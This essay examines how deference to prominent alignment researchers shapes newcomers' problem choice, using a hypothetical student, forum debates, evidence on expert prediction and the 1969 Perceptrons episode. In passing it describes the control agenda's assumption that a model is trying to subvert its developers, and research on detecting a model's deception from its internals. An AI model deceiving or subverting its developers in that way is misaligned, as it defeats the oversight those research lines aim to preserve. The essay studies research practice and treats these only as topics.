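# Deference to prominent researchers and the choice of problems in AI alignment

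## What deference is, and how alignment researchers come to a problem

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. The field is about twenty-five years old, most of its growth is recent, and a few well-known people have strongly influenced what everyone else works on. People disagree about whether that influence helps or harms. The dispute concerns *problem choice*, which is a researcher's decision about which question to work on and how, and *deference*, which is adopting a belief or plan because someone else holds it, without checking the reasons oneself.

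### Why the field gets weak feedback

People rely on each other's judgement most when mistakes are slow to show, as they are in alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts alignment with capabilities research, the work of making models more able, where a team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, changes the training and tries again. The equivalent test for alignment would be to deploy a powerful system and see whether it does something harmful that nobody intended, which nobody can safely do. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests, weaker models with deliberately implanted faults, and probes of a model's internal activity. Someone must then judge how much a good result on a substitute shows about the powerful system. The paper includes choosing between research directions among the tasks that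 have no clear criteria and on which human judgement goes systematically wrong.

The approaches also lack a shared standard for judging results. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, records what each approach assumes about the AI systems it is meant for. People who work on "control" assume that the model is already trying to subvert its developers, and ask how to get useful work out of it anyway. People who improve models by repeated rounds of training mostly assume that deception is hard for a model and that progress will be smooth, so a result they consider important may mean little to the first group. The target is also in dispute. As Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, a system could follow a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, and these can conflict. At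 least until recently, the field also kept poor records of its failures. An earlier survey, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), said that researchers had almost no shared knowledge of which ideas others had abandoned, or why.

Feedback on alignment research is better than it was, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can score, but it describes these evaluations as only proxies for misalignment in deployment. A newcomer can learn fairly quickly whether a method reduces one measured fault, but will probably ask somebody senior whether the whole research programme would work on much stronger systems.

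### The people and organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that now wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment. Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research to his work. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. He led alignment research at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, according to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). In September 2026 he announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, is a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability,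 which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the workings of its internal parts. Neel Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind and is the first author of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), in which his team explains a change of strategy.

Academic rank explains little of this prominence. Jay (2026) recounts in *200亿美元…史上最贵AI自媒体* that Olah left the University of Toronto after a year and made his name with a blog that explained machine learning. Some of these people also help decide who gets jobs, computing power or access to unreleased models, so they can influence people who don't agree with them.

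### Deferring and learning

A researcher who hears an argument from Christiano, checks every step and finds it sound has not deferred to him, even though the idea was his. Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, describes two ways of listening to a talk. One is to learn what the speaker believes well enough to predict their answer to a new question. The other is to scrap the speaker "for parts", keeping whichever pieces of the argument hold up by themselves. The essay *Epistemic deference* sets a demanding test for no longer deferring: one must know the full story, including the reasoning of people who disagree.

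By that test, almost everybody defers about something. Shlegeris borrows a metaphor from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician who has not yet proved a step can write the keyword "sorry" there, and Lean will treat the step as proved and check the rest. Shlegeris wants people to know where the sorrys are in their own arguments. Someone might write "because Nick Bostrom says so" next to one step, citing the philosopher who wrote early and influential work on the dangers of AI. They may still believe the conclusion, but they now know what kind of news should change their mind. So asking which steps a person takes on trust is usually more informative than asking whether they defer.

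People who defer to someone can also misunderstand what that person believes. Benson-Tilsen (2022), in *Dangers of deference*, uses "deference" broadly, to include believing what people say, following their orders, and adopting their intentions and stances. He distinguishes trusting what a person says from trusting beliefs that the follower has inferred from the person's behaviour. If a senior researcher works on a problem because she is good at it, her followers may wrongly conclude that she thinks it is the most important problem in the field, and adopt that belief themselves.

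Setting deference aside leaves a person's *independent impression*, which MichaelA (2021), in *Independent impressions*, defines as what they would believe without taking into account what others believe or how trustworthy they are. It can draw on other people's reasons, but not on the mere fact that they hold a view. An all-things-considered belief gives weight to that fact as well. MichaelA's independent impression was that a permanent dystopia might well be more likely than human extinction and deserved more attention than it got. Few people who had thought hard about such risks seemed to agree, so he moved some way towards their view and let the adjusted belief guide his research and career. He still recommends reporting the unadjusted impression, since otherwise a community may become too certain and too uniform in its beliefs.

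Alignment researchers often call an independent impression an "inside view". Forecasters use the phrase differently, to mean judging a case by its own details instead of by the record of similar cases. Emrik, a commenter on MichaelA's post, doubted that anyone keeps the two kinds of belief apart for long, because peers' opinions influence what feels like one's own judgement. If Emrik is right, researchers probably defer more than they report.

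### Believing in a programme and working on it

People defer to others about both facts and what to do. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) lists two questions, among others, on which people must often defer: how feasible safe artificial general intelligence is, and what to work on to reduce the risk. An answer to the first does not settle the second. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. A newcomer who took this on trust would still have to choose an approach to work on.

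A researcher can sometimes do more good by joining a programme that is less likely to succeed. In a hypothetical case, programme A has 300 researchers and a 30% chance of success, while programme B has three researchers and a 5% chance. If one more person would raise A's chance by 0.01 percentage points and B's by 0.2, and success would be worth the same either way, that person would do twenty times as much good at B, even though B will probably fail. Real researchers don't have such exact estimates, but the difference between believing a programme will succeed and having reason to pursue it doesn't depend on the exact figures. People also take up a problem to learn a skill, or because it suits them.

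MichaelA and a commenter called xccf argued over what this means for a whole community. xccf suggested that if everybody works from an independent impression, the spread of effort will roughly match the spread of opinion, whereas people who all act on one shared belief may concentrate on the most popular scenario. MichaelA replied that a shared belief can include uncertainty, and that a community can then divide the work as an investor divides a portfolio. He also gave the example of Alice, who thinks X is most important, and Bob, who thinks Y is. If each respects the other's judgement and Alice is much better suited to Y, both may be happiest with Alice working on Y and Bob on X. His reply seems right, but it depends on somebody knowing who is already working on what, as xccf pointed out, and the field's patchy records make that difficult.

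The number of people working on a research programme is therefore poor evidence of how many believe in it. Two hundred people may work on a programme that few of them expect to succeed, and a programme that many researchers believe in may have no staff because nobody will fund it.

### Four routes from a prominent person to a newcomer's project

In a hypothetical case, Ruth has just finished a degree in statistics and wants a first project in alignment. The best-known researcher in the area that interests her is Varga, who studies how to detect deception from a model's internal activity. Varga could affect her choice in at least four ways.

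Ruth may believe Varga when he says in a talk that his approach is the most promising one. She has no way to check, so she raises her estimate of the approach and signs up. People can apparently be persuaded this way by a researcher's reputation, with little argument. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* includes the complaint that Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post, which treated catastrophe as almost certain, had a large effect without offering substantial arguments, and would have had far less if anyone else had written it.

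Ruth may instead copy Varga. He hasn't recommended anything, but his papers are the ones she has read. She adopts his question, his software and his choice of test models because that is what a project in this area looks like to her. She might have no opinion on whether detecting deception is the most important problem.

The third route is through resources. Ruth may privately prefer to study a different question, whether a model that behaves well on short tasks also behaves well on long ones, but find that the only paid place with a mentor is in Varga's group. This can happen even if Varga doesn't control the money himself, because funders may prefer projects like his. Such places are scarce in reality. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate is now nearly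 as low as Harvard's.

Lastly, Varga's presence may deter Ruth. Ruth has an idea for a rival method of detecting deception, but she drops it because she expects Varga's twenty-person group to get there first, or expects Varga to review her paper and dislike it. This can happen without Varga doing anything. Gatekeeping can also be formal. According to Transformer, membership of the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, requires "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Deterrence is probably the hardest influence to observe, because people who are deterred from working on a problem don't publish papers on it.

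Only the first two routes can involve deference. Belief, imitation and money draw Ruth towards Varga's problem, while deterrence drives her away from it. Her route also affects how she would respond if Varga's position changed. If she had believed him, she would reconsider at once if he announced that he had lost faith in his approach. If she had come for the salary, she could stay until the grant ran out. If he had deterred her, she might return with her rival method if he left the field.

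Real cases mix the routes, and even the person concerned may struggle to separate them. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) discusses his past work on decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. In 2016 he would have defended it with a long chain of reasoning about the design of possible minds. He now wishes he had answered "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and added that it seemed interesting and that he knew mathematics. Wei Dai, who had disputed several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgements years before, asked in the comments what had really caused the deference, and wondered about youth, a human wish to defer to someone, and a salary from an organisation that Yudkowsky had founded. Benson-Tilsen granted the wish to defer but rejected the salary, which he said he took as an added obligation not to defer. His answer may well be accurate,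 but an outsider cannot check it from his choice of topic, which would be the same whether or not the salary had influenced him.

### Three views of the influence

One view is that newcomers benefit from following senior researchers, who have had more time to think and have heard more of the arguments. Shlegeris thinks such deference is often healthy, but warns that people who only defer never learn to think for themselves. A second view, for which Benson-Tilsen is a main source, is that deference makes many people's beliefs and choices wrong in the same way, so the field settles on an approach before anyone has properly explored the alternatives. A third view is that what people work on depends mostly on money, jobs and mentors rather than on their beliefs. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, took this view when he attributed the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability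 to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers", as Transformer reports.

Parts of all three could be true at once. They conflict most directly over why researchers choose the problems they do. If the main reason is belief, better arguments and more candour about who is deferring to whom could change which problems get worked on. But researchers who choose mainly on the basis of salaries and supervision would still crowd into whatever funders liked, however candid everyone was. The three also conflict over whether leaders keep others out. The case for following leaders is much weaker if the alternatives look unpromising only because nobody dared to try them.

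The first view also assumes that the researchers who get the most attention are roughly those with the best judgement. Newcomers usually can't tell who has the best judgement, so they follow whoever is well known. That is a sensible shortcut if those people became well known through good work, but a bad one if fame simply brings more fame. Even when a leader has excellent judgement, it is a separate question how many people should follow them. A programme that needs shared tools and a large team may achieve nothing until many people join it. But when there are several approaches that need few resources and might each fail for a different reason, the two-hundredth person on the most popular approach probably adds less than the second person on another.

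## The case for working on what senior researchers recommend

Suppose Ruth, the newcomer with a statistics degree, takes Varga's advice and works on detecting deception from a model's internal activity. Whether she has chosen well depends on questions she has never studied, such as whether capable models are likely to deceive their developers, whether deception leaves a recognisable trace inside a model, and whether results from the small models she can afford hold for large ones. If she spent six months seriously studying each question, she would run no experiments for eighteen months, and her answers might still be worse than Varga's. She could instead accept his answers for now and start the project.

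### Too many questions for one person

In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen argues that a person can become an expert on almost any small set of questions, but not on most of the questions they care about. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, he suggests picking one question every month or year, starting the long process of becoming an expert on it, and deferring on the rest. He considers deferring respectable as long as people admit to it.

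Wei Dai thought this was a poor excuse for deferring to Yudkowsky about AI risk. He wrote that someone who planned to spend a career on the subject could first have become an expert on its main strategic questions. Benson-Tilsen replied that becoming an expert on even one of those questions would take at least a career, and that he certainly couldn't have done it as a young newcomer. Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky had also been young when he did much of his strategic thinking, and that later arrivals could build on what he had written.

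Dai's objection is strong against a researcher who still takes the field's strategy on trust after ten years in it, but much weaker against someone choosing a first project, who has had little time to assess that strategy.

### Knowledge that papers leave out

Researchers often call good judgement about research "taste". Neel Nanda, in *My research process* (2025), uses the word for the intuitions that guide any decision with no obvious way to find the right answer, from choosing a problem to deciding which odd result is worth pursuing. He thinks people mostly learn taste, and that they learn it slowly because they get few examples. An experiment can give a result within hours or days, but a researcher may wait months to find out whether the idea behind it was good.

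A mentor can shorten the wait. Nanda advises newcomers to predict what their mentor will say about a decision, compare the prediction with the answer, and ask about any difference. That gives them many more examples than their own projects could. Published papers are a worse source, because journals and conferences favour successes. The problem is probably worse in alignment, because researchers have kept such poor records of what they tried and abandoned. If Varga spent a year on a method that failed and never wrote it up, Ruth can only learn about it by talking to him.

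Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* tells people with little research experience to make finding the best possible mentor their main priority. But Ngo adds that most of the best researchers and mentors don't yet work on alignment, so a newcomer may do better in the lab of a professor who works on something else. The value of tacit knowledge is therefore a good reason to work closely with someone experienced, but a weaker reason to adopt the research problem of a famous person one has only read.

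### Work that needs many hands

Some research programmes produce little until many people use the same tools and methods. If twelve researchers each write their own software and test it on their own models, they will struggle to compare results. If all twelve adopt one person's software and models, each can build on the others' results. They can go along with the choice without believing it was the best one, as engineers on a large project do. Formal models of divided effort quantify this benefit, and some people suspect that a new field can even gain from leaders who keep rivals out for a while.

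The benefit depends on the kind of work. According to *A note about differential technological development*, many people can observe the behaviour of current AI systems in parallel, but work that needs a good theoretical framework is more serial. In the worst case, a new generation of researchers has to grow up with the half-finished framework before anyone can complete it. A hundred extra people could therefore greatly speed up model testing but hardly speed up work on a theory of what goals are.

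### The price of waiting

Ruth may not have eighteen months to spare. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how quickly AI models are improving at designing experiments and put their estimate into an existing forecast of AI progress. This moved the forecast's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes the recent trend continues. Still, a five-year doctorate begun in autumn 2026 would end after both dates.

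Short timelines make it harder to justify spending time on choosing a project, but doing so can still be worthwhile. If Ruth has 24 months in which her work could matter, three months spent choosing leaves her 21. Those three months are worthwhile if they raise the value of each remaining month by more than a seventh, which seems possible when some projects are worth several times as much as others. If she spent 18 months choosing, she would have six left, and each would have to be worth four times as much to make up for the lost time.

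Many people have also taken the belief that time is short from others. Benson-Tilsen thinks the consensus that artificial general intelligence will arrive within a decade is somewhat overconfident, and less of a consensus than it seems. He would like people to say so if they believe it mainly because everyone around them does. If Ruth hurries into Varga's project because everyone around her believes time is short, she is deferring to others on how much time is left as well as on which project to choose.

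### Acting on an incomplete argument

Few people could act if they first had to check every step of their reasoning. Buck Shlegeris says he came to believe in alignment research after hearing roughly this argument: superintelligence would be a big deal, it wasn't clear how to pick a good goal for one, and it might be valuable to work that out. He was convinced at once, and only later noticed that the argument assumed away several possibilities. AI systems might gain power gradually, which would make extinction a less clear outcome. Some other drastic technology might come first. Or useful work might be impossible until people knew more about how anyone would build such systems.

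Shlegeris thinks these objections have good answers, and ten years later he still believed the conclusion, so he doesn't regret being persuaded. He says his mistake was not realising that he had only a sketch of an argument. Someone who makes that mistake may repeat the argument where it doesn't apply, or fail to recognise an objection that should change their mind. Shlegeris once asked an AI safety researcher how a project would help align powerful systems if it went as well as possible, and the researcher hadn't really thought about it.

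On his account, heuristic reasons are enough to believe something and act on it, provided the person knows which steps are missing. How many steps they should fill in depends on their job. He wants researchers to try to understand the whole path from their work to a good outcome, but he doesn't want people in operations to feel insecure if they don't understand it. He thinks that, in practice, conclusions usually rest on many separate arguments, so a person can drop one without reconsidering everything.

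### The pressure to have an inside view

Newcomers also hear the opposite advice, that they must form an inside view of AI safety and not work on something merely because cleverer people care about it. Some have found this paralysing. Ruth could take the advice to mean that, before she graduates, she must work out for herself whether AI is dangerous and which research programme is best, in case she commits to the wrong one. She would be trying to settle, with a few months' reading, two questions that the cleverer people still disagree about after years. She might reasonably conclude that the field isn't for her and take a job in finance.

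The advice exaggerates how much she is risking, since a three-month internship commits her to very little. She would probably also learn more about whether the work is useful from the internship than from three months of reading. Nanda thinks it is normal to rely heavily on mentors or established research directions early in a career, and warns that trying to force good judgement too soon can backfire.

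Ruth will still need a view of her own eventually. Research involves hundreds of small decisions, and she will make them better if she understands why the project is supposed to matter. That understanding will also make it easier to keep going when experiments fail, but she can develop it while she works. Averaging the opinions of several careful people may well give her more accurate beliefs about the whole field than thinking alone would.

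### How good is senior researchers' judgement?

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski proposes accepting another person's authority over one's beliefs when believing what they believe is more likely to lead to the truth than working it out oneself. By that standard, Varga can be wrong often and still be worth following, as long as Ruth would be wrong more often on her own.

Some direct evidence suggests that AI researchers are poor at predicting which ideas will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 natural language processing researchers to compare pairs of competing ideas from published papers and say which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five people judged each pair, all with relevant backgrounds, and about two-thirds of them had published on the topic. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the 45 pairs,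 about the same as chance.

Wen and colleagues also picked the best performer on each of the five topics, and together these people scored 60%. They used the same questions to select these people and to score them, so the result isn't evidence of skill. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing independently at random would average nearly 70%. The outcomes were at least partly predictable, since a language model trained on 6,000 earlier pairs got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, and 77% of a much larger set.

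Experience may still be useful despite this result. The sample was small, the pairs came from a subset chosen to be challenging, and the researchers spent about nine minutes on each. Nobody tested beginners, so we don't know whether they would have done worse, which is what matters for Ruth. Predicting which of two methods will win on a benchmark is also different from judging whether a research programme will help with much stronger AI systems. But predicting benchmark results is probably easier to learn, because researchers see the results within months. If experts do this badly at it, their confidence about whole programmes deserves less weight than their seniority suggests.

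Experience should count most where people quickly learn whether they were right. Nanda expects researchers to improve much faster at designing experiments than at choosing problems, and observes that they generally become confident in their intuitions long before those intuitions are correct. So Ruth has more reason to trust Varga about which control experiment to run than about whether deception is the most important problem to study.

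Ruth may not need Varga's help with experiments so much. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and 24 human experts the same research problems and compared how efficiently they designed experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing time of the best human attempts to reach the same results. But the problems were fixed in advance and gave quick feedback, so the comparison did not test the choice of problem, where Ruth most needs good advice and Varga's experience is hardest to check.

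Time in the field can even make judgement worse. Shlegeris wrote that effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, generally have better opinions the longer they have been involved. Ngo replied that this fails wherever the community is systematically wrong. Long-standing members will then have worse opinions than newcomers, and nobody inside will notice because they all share the error. Shlegeris answered that he meant his claim was true on average. He may be right, but that doesn't help Ruth identify the questions on which the insiders are all mistaken.

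### Which experts?

Advice to defer to experts is incomplete until someone specifies which experts. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* (2026) makes this point about forecasts of AI progress. A newcomer would end up with quite different beliefs depending on whether they deferred to the combined forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, to Yudkowsky, or to a typical machine learning professor who has hardly thought about the question. To choose between forecasters with good records and the heads of AI companies, the newcomer must first judge for themselves whether calibration or inside information matters more.

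Even the standing of Yudkowsky, the field's founder, is disputed. Benson-Tilsen calls him the best strategic thinker on extinction risk from AI, but thinks people deferred to him too much. Dai suggests separating the skill of explaining the background to a strategic problem from the skill of choosing a direction. He thinks Yudkowsky is good at explaining, but that people deferred to him too much about which direction to take. A commenter on *Dangers of deference* proposed relying on mainstream thinkers over contrarians, but in alignment's early years that rule would have steered most people away from the field.

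Ruth can't easily settle this by checking who has been right about other things. The philosopher Adam Elga noticed that when two people disagree about a whole cluster of related questions, setting aside everything in dispute may leave nothing by which to judge who is more reliable. To decide whether to trust Christiano or Yudkowsky about the difficulty of alignment, Ruth could consider their views on how fast AI will improve and how models learn goals, but those are also contested.

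A researcher can still choose a project when the senior researchers she trusts disagree. If she trusts four of them equally and each recommends a different programme, she might give each a 25% chance of being right, but dividing her week among all four programmes would probably get her nowhere on any of them. She can join the one that suits her skills and work within its assumptions without believing its leader more than the other three.

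### Deferring about what to investigate

Another commenter on *Dangers of deference* suggested a milder position for people whose role is to explore new ideas. They should mostly defer about the value of information, meaning how useful it would be to look into something, rather than about the conclusion. If somebody they trust is confident of a surprising claim, they make a note to investigate what that person investigated, using their own judgement throughout. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was a better place to defer. He also suggested building a separate theory of each person's outlook, so that Ruth would rely on Varga to tell her what Varga's theory is, but not whether it is true.

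Checking a senior researcher's claim can make sense even when the claim is probably false. Suppose Ruth has a two-year project of her own and thinks there is a 10% chance that Varga's problem is three times as valuable to work on. Spending two weeks checking would reduce the value of her project by about 2%. If the check gives a reliable answer, it offers a 10% chance of nearly tripling that value, an expected gain of almost 20%. The case for checking is much weaker if she couldn't find out who was right in two weeks, as is likely for the largest strategic questions in alignment. On those she may have to accept somebody's conclusion provisionally or remain uncertain.

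People who hold the milder position concede that a senior researcher's confidence is a poor substitute for reasons, which fits the little evidence there is about expert prediction. But they still let senior researchers decide where newcomers look. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) tells people to be especially careful about deferring on background questions that strongly direct what they go on to investigate. He writes that people often leave such questions alone for years, and by then their research lives depend on the answers. Ruth could check every claim Varga makes and still never think of a problem that he hasn't raised.

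## The case that deference makes a field settle too early

The field loses very little if one newcomer takes her questions from Varga, but if two hundred do, there may be nobody left to notice what Varga has missed. The result would be *premature convergence*, in which a field settles on one approach before anyone has tested the alternatives enough to drop them. Benson-Tilsen's *Dangers of deference* lists the ways this can happen, and he returned to the subject in several posts in November 2025. He worries about the side effects of deferring, most of which would occur even if everybody followed an excellent researcher.

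### Opinions without their reasons

Suppose Varga thinks small models are good enough for studying deception, because he found the same internal signs of lying in models of five sizes. Ruth has adopted his belief but doesn't know about the experiments. Another group then reports that the signs vanish in models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning. Varga realises at once that his five models had very little of it, so he has reason to doubt his belief. Ruth can't tell whether the new result matters, and has to wait for Varga to react.

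Benson-Tilsen thinks deferring to others also weakens people's motivation, because working on a project is discouraging when you can't fully see why it is good. He also thinks people who expect to defer have less reason to look for new information, since it won't change what they do. If Ruth will follow Varga whatever the other group finds, she may not bother to read their paper. Benson-Tilsen offers no data for either effect, though both seem plausible.

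### One source, many voices

Ruth may also hear Varga's opinion from several people without realising that it is his. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, a 2022 forum post, raises this worry about "timelines", or forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. It suggests that few people who quote a date have worked it out themselves, and that everyone's knowledge may come from the same ten or so people. Those who treat each repetition as new evidence will be more confident than they should be.

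A commenter on the post suggested that someone with no evidence of their own should multiply their starting odds by the other person's odds. Say Ruth starts at even odds that powerful AI will arrive within ten years, and three colleagues each put the odds at 3 to 1. If the three reached their views separately, the rule gives her odds of 27 to 1, or about 96%. If all three were repeating Varga, she has heard only one opinion, and her odds should be 3 to 1, or 75%.

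Another commenter recalled a similar case from 2018. More than a dozen people had told him, on the word of smart people they trusted, that AI would soon pass some threshold. He asked a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The commenter had forgotten what the threshold was, but remembered that Hassabis was right about a year later. So double counting can make people too sure of a claim even when it is true.

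Asking for arguments doesn't fully solve the problem. A third commenter pointed out that when someone gives technical reasons for a forecast, listeners may think the reasons persuaded them when they just trusted the speaker. They also hear only the arguments the speaker chose to pass on.

### Mistakes in common

When people think separately, one person can catch another's mistake. If ten researchers each have a 20% chance of overlooking a workable approach, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten overlook it is about one in ten million. If nine of them copy the tenth, the chance is 20%. Real researchers read the same papers and talk to each other, so their chance falls somewhere in between.

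Benson-Tilsen's main example in *The problem of graceful deference* is what he calls Yudkowsky's "founder effects". He thinks the people trying to reduce extinction risk from AI put too much into technical research and too little into "social victory", his term for convincing everyone not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He blames everyone who deferred, not only Yudkowsky, and thinks they could have been more open to approaches they didn't want to work on themselves or didn't know how to evaluate.

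Wei Dai blamed Yudkowsky's judgement and people's failure to question it. Dai said it was obvious at the time that Yudkowsky was wrong to aim for a technological victory without worrying enough that this would inspire others to try the same, to think a small team could win the race to AGI while also making it safe, and to concentrate on takeover by misaligned AI while neglecting other risks. Benson-Tilsen replied that this was the point of his example, since deference had done harm even when people deferred to the best strategist.

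Both accounts predict the same crowding into technical work, so it is hard to tell who is right. No one knows whether an earlier campaign against building AGI would have achieved much, either. Benson-Tilsen himself thinks Yudkowsky has probably done more than anyone to make a social victory possible, by building the community that might bring it about.

### Copying what a leader seems to believe

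A leader's public statements, like his choice of problem, can mislead followers about what he believes. Varga might privately consider today's tests for deception poor but tell a parliamentary committee that they are a sound basis for regulation, because he thinks a weak rule is better than none. Ruth watches the hearing and builds her project on the tests. Benson-Tilsen lists this danger separately from ordinary misunderstanding, since a public performance meant for outsiders can also mislead the leader's own followers.

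The problem can arise even if Varga is completely candid. Benson-Tilsen explained to a commenter that people usually act on a cruder version of their beliefs than the one they would defend. Varga may doubt that deception is a single thing, but he has to label his training examples somehow, so he marks each one "honest" or "deceptive". Ruth learns the subject from his dataset and assumes the two labels are his theory of deception. When an example fits neither label, she picks the closer one, even though the poor fit is a good reason to rethink the categories.

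### Following whoever is followed

When newcomers follow a well-known researcher, they make that researcher better known, which gives the next newcomer slightly more reason to do the same. This can contribute to an information cascade, in which each person rationally ignores their own evidence and copies those who chose before. Formal models of herding give the conditions for this. Besides copying a choice of project, these newcomers are choosing whose opinions to adopt on everything else.

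Benson-Tilsen also thinks that funding work based on other people's opinions allows hype, fraud and grabs for power. A grantmaker who funds mechanistic interpretability because people she respects praise it, for example, will struggle to distinguish a serious proposal from one that merely uses the right vocabulary, and applicants will learn to use that vocabulary.

### How a borrowed date decides what looks worthwhile

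Benson-Tilsen wrote in November 2025 that most of the resources for reducing extinction risk from AI were being used on the assumption that AGI would arrive in under a decade. A researcher who accepts that timeline can choose a problem to fit it before she has compared the problems themselves.

Suppose Ruth is choosing between testing current models for deception, which would take three years, and developing a theory of how AI systems acquire goals, which would take fifteen. The theory would be five times as valuable as the tests, but either project is useful only if she finishes it before AGI arrives. The table gives each project's expected value under two forecasts, with the finished tests worth one unit.

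| Forecast | Chance AGI takes over 3 years | Chance AGI takes over 15 years | Value of testing | Value of theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sooner | 80% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Later | 90% | 40% | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Ruth should choose testing if she believes the first forecast and theory if she believes the second. If she took her forecast from the people around her, they have in effect chosen her project, even if nobody mentioned either project to her. If hundreds of newcomers do the same, nobody will develop the theory. Later newcomers may then take its lack of results as a sign that it was never promising.

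The presumption may be right. If superintelligence is as close as Jaffe and Sherburn's adjusted forecast suggests, almost any fifteen-year project is a poor bet. Benson-Tilsen also has a stake in this, because he considers raising human intelligence a better use of effort than technical alignment research, and it would probably take well over a decade to produce results. But his complaint holds whichever date is right, because people who take their date from someone else can't tell how confident to be in it or which news should make them change it.

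### Whether anyone checks

A field could cope with a lot of deference if somebody regularly checked the results that others relied on. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for signs of such checking in a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Four were about RLHF, three about red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and safety evaluation, two about mechanistic interpretability and one about robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim.

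With only ten papers, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 0 to 27.8%. Navaie coded all ten alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. He is now working on a sample of at least thirty papers with two coders. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations or remaining risks in some substance, which was another of his measures.

The measure also misses replications done after a paper is published, which a larger sample won't fix. A result that five other groups later confirmed would still score zero, because the paper reporting it couldn't cite work that hadn't been done yet. The pilot therefore suggests that alignment researchers rarely get outside checks before they publish, but reveals little about what happens afterwards. It also can't show that deference is the cause. Navaie thinks the light peer review of mainstream AI encourages "polite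 deference", but researchers may also skip replications because they get little credit for them.

### Neural networks after 1969

AI itself has a famous precedent. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of simple neural networks. Research on neural networks fell to a very low level in the 1970s and revived in the 1980s, and today's leading AI systems are all neural networks. In the popular version of the story, researchers abandoned a good idea because everybody believed two eminent critics.

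Frank Rosenblatt, who had gone to school with Minsky, developed the perceptron. In its simplest form, it gives each input a weight, adds up the weights of the inputs that are on, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights after mistakes. Rosenblatt showed that it will eventually learn any classification that some setting of its weights can produce.

But no setting will produce some very simple classifications. Suppose the machine has two inputs and should fire when exactly one of them is on. It must stay silent when both are off, so the threshold can't be below zero. Either input alone should make it fire, so each weight must exceed the threshold. Both weights are therefore positive and their sum also exceeds the threshold, so the machine wrongly fires when both inputs are on. An extra layer of units between the inputs and the output removes this limit,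 but in the 1960s nobody had a reliable way to train a network with several adjustable layers.

Minsky and Papert proved their results about single-layer machines and offered only a pessimistic intuition about networks with more layers. Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that the whole approach was hopeless. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted to "some hostility" behind the research, and to wanting to stop money and effort going into what he thought were misguided applications. But he said that more than half of the book was about surprising things that perceptrons could do, and he blamed the broader conclusion on a habit in AI of looking for one mechanism that explains everything. People who relied on the book's reputation believed much more than Minsky and Papert had proved.

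The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved, and his account weakens the popular story. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) shows that the field was in trouble well before 1969. Rosenblatt himself had published a list of fifteen unsolved problems in 1962. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford "tried, and tried, and tried" to train networks with several layers. They failed, and by about 1966 had moved on to signal processing, where their methods worked well. A group at the Stanford Research Institute was stuck on the same problem and running out of money, so it turned to building a robot. Marvin Denicoff, who had worked at the US Navy's research office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before the book came out.

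Olazaran calls the book the final "push", but he thinks Minsky's influence began earlier. Minsky had been arguing against perceptrons in public since the late 1950s, and had been a consultant to the Stanford Research Institute group, which hired one of his former students when it changed direction. Olazaran thinks Minsky probably influenced the change of direction. But the group's own members told Olazaran that the main reasons were the lack of technical progress and the shortage of money.

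Five years later, Olazaran (1996) argued in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* that the book came to count as a refutation of neural networks because of the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach that programs computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules. By then symbolic AI had its own institutions, authority and system for allocating resources. His thesis describes how its researchers had the support of ARPA, the US military's main funder of AI, and far better access to computers. This history fits at least as well with the view that money and jobs steer a field as with the view that deference does.

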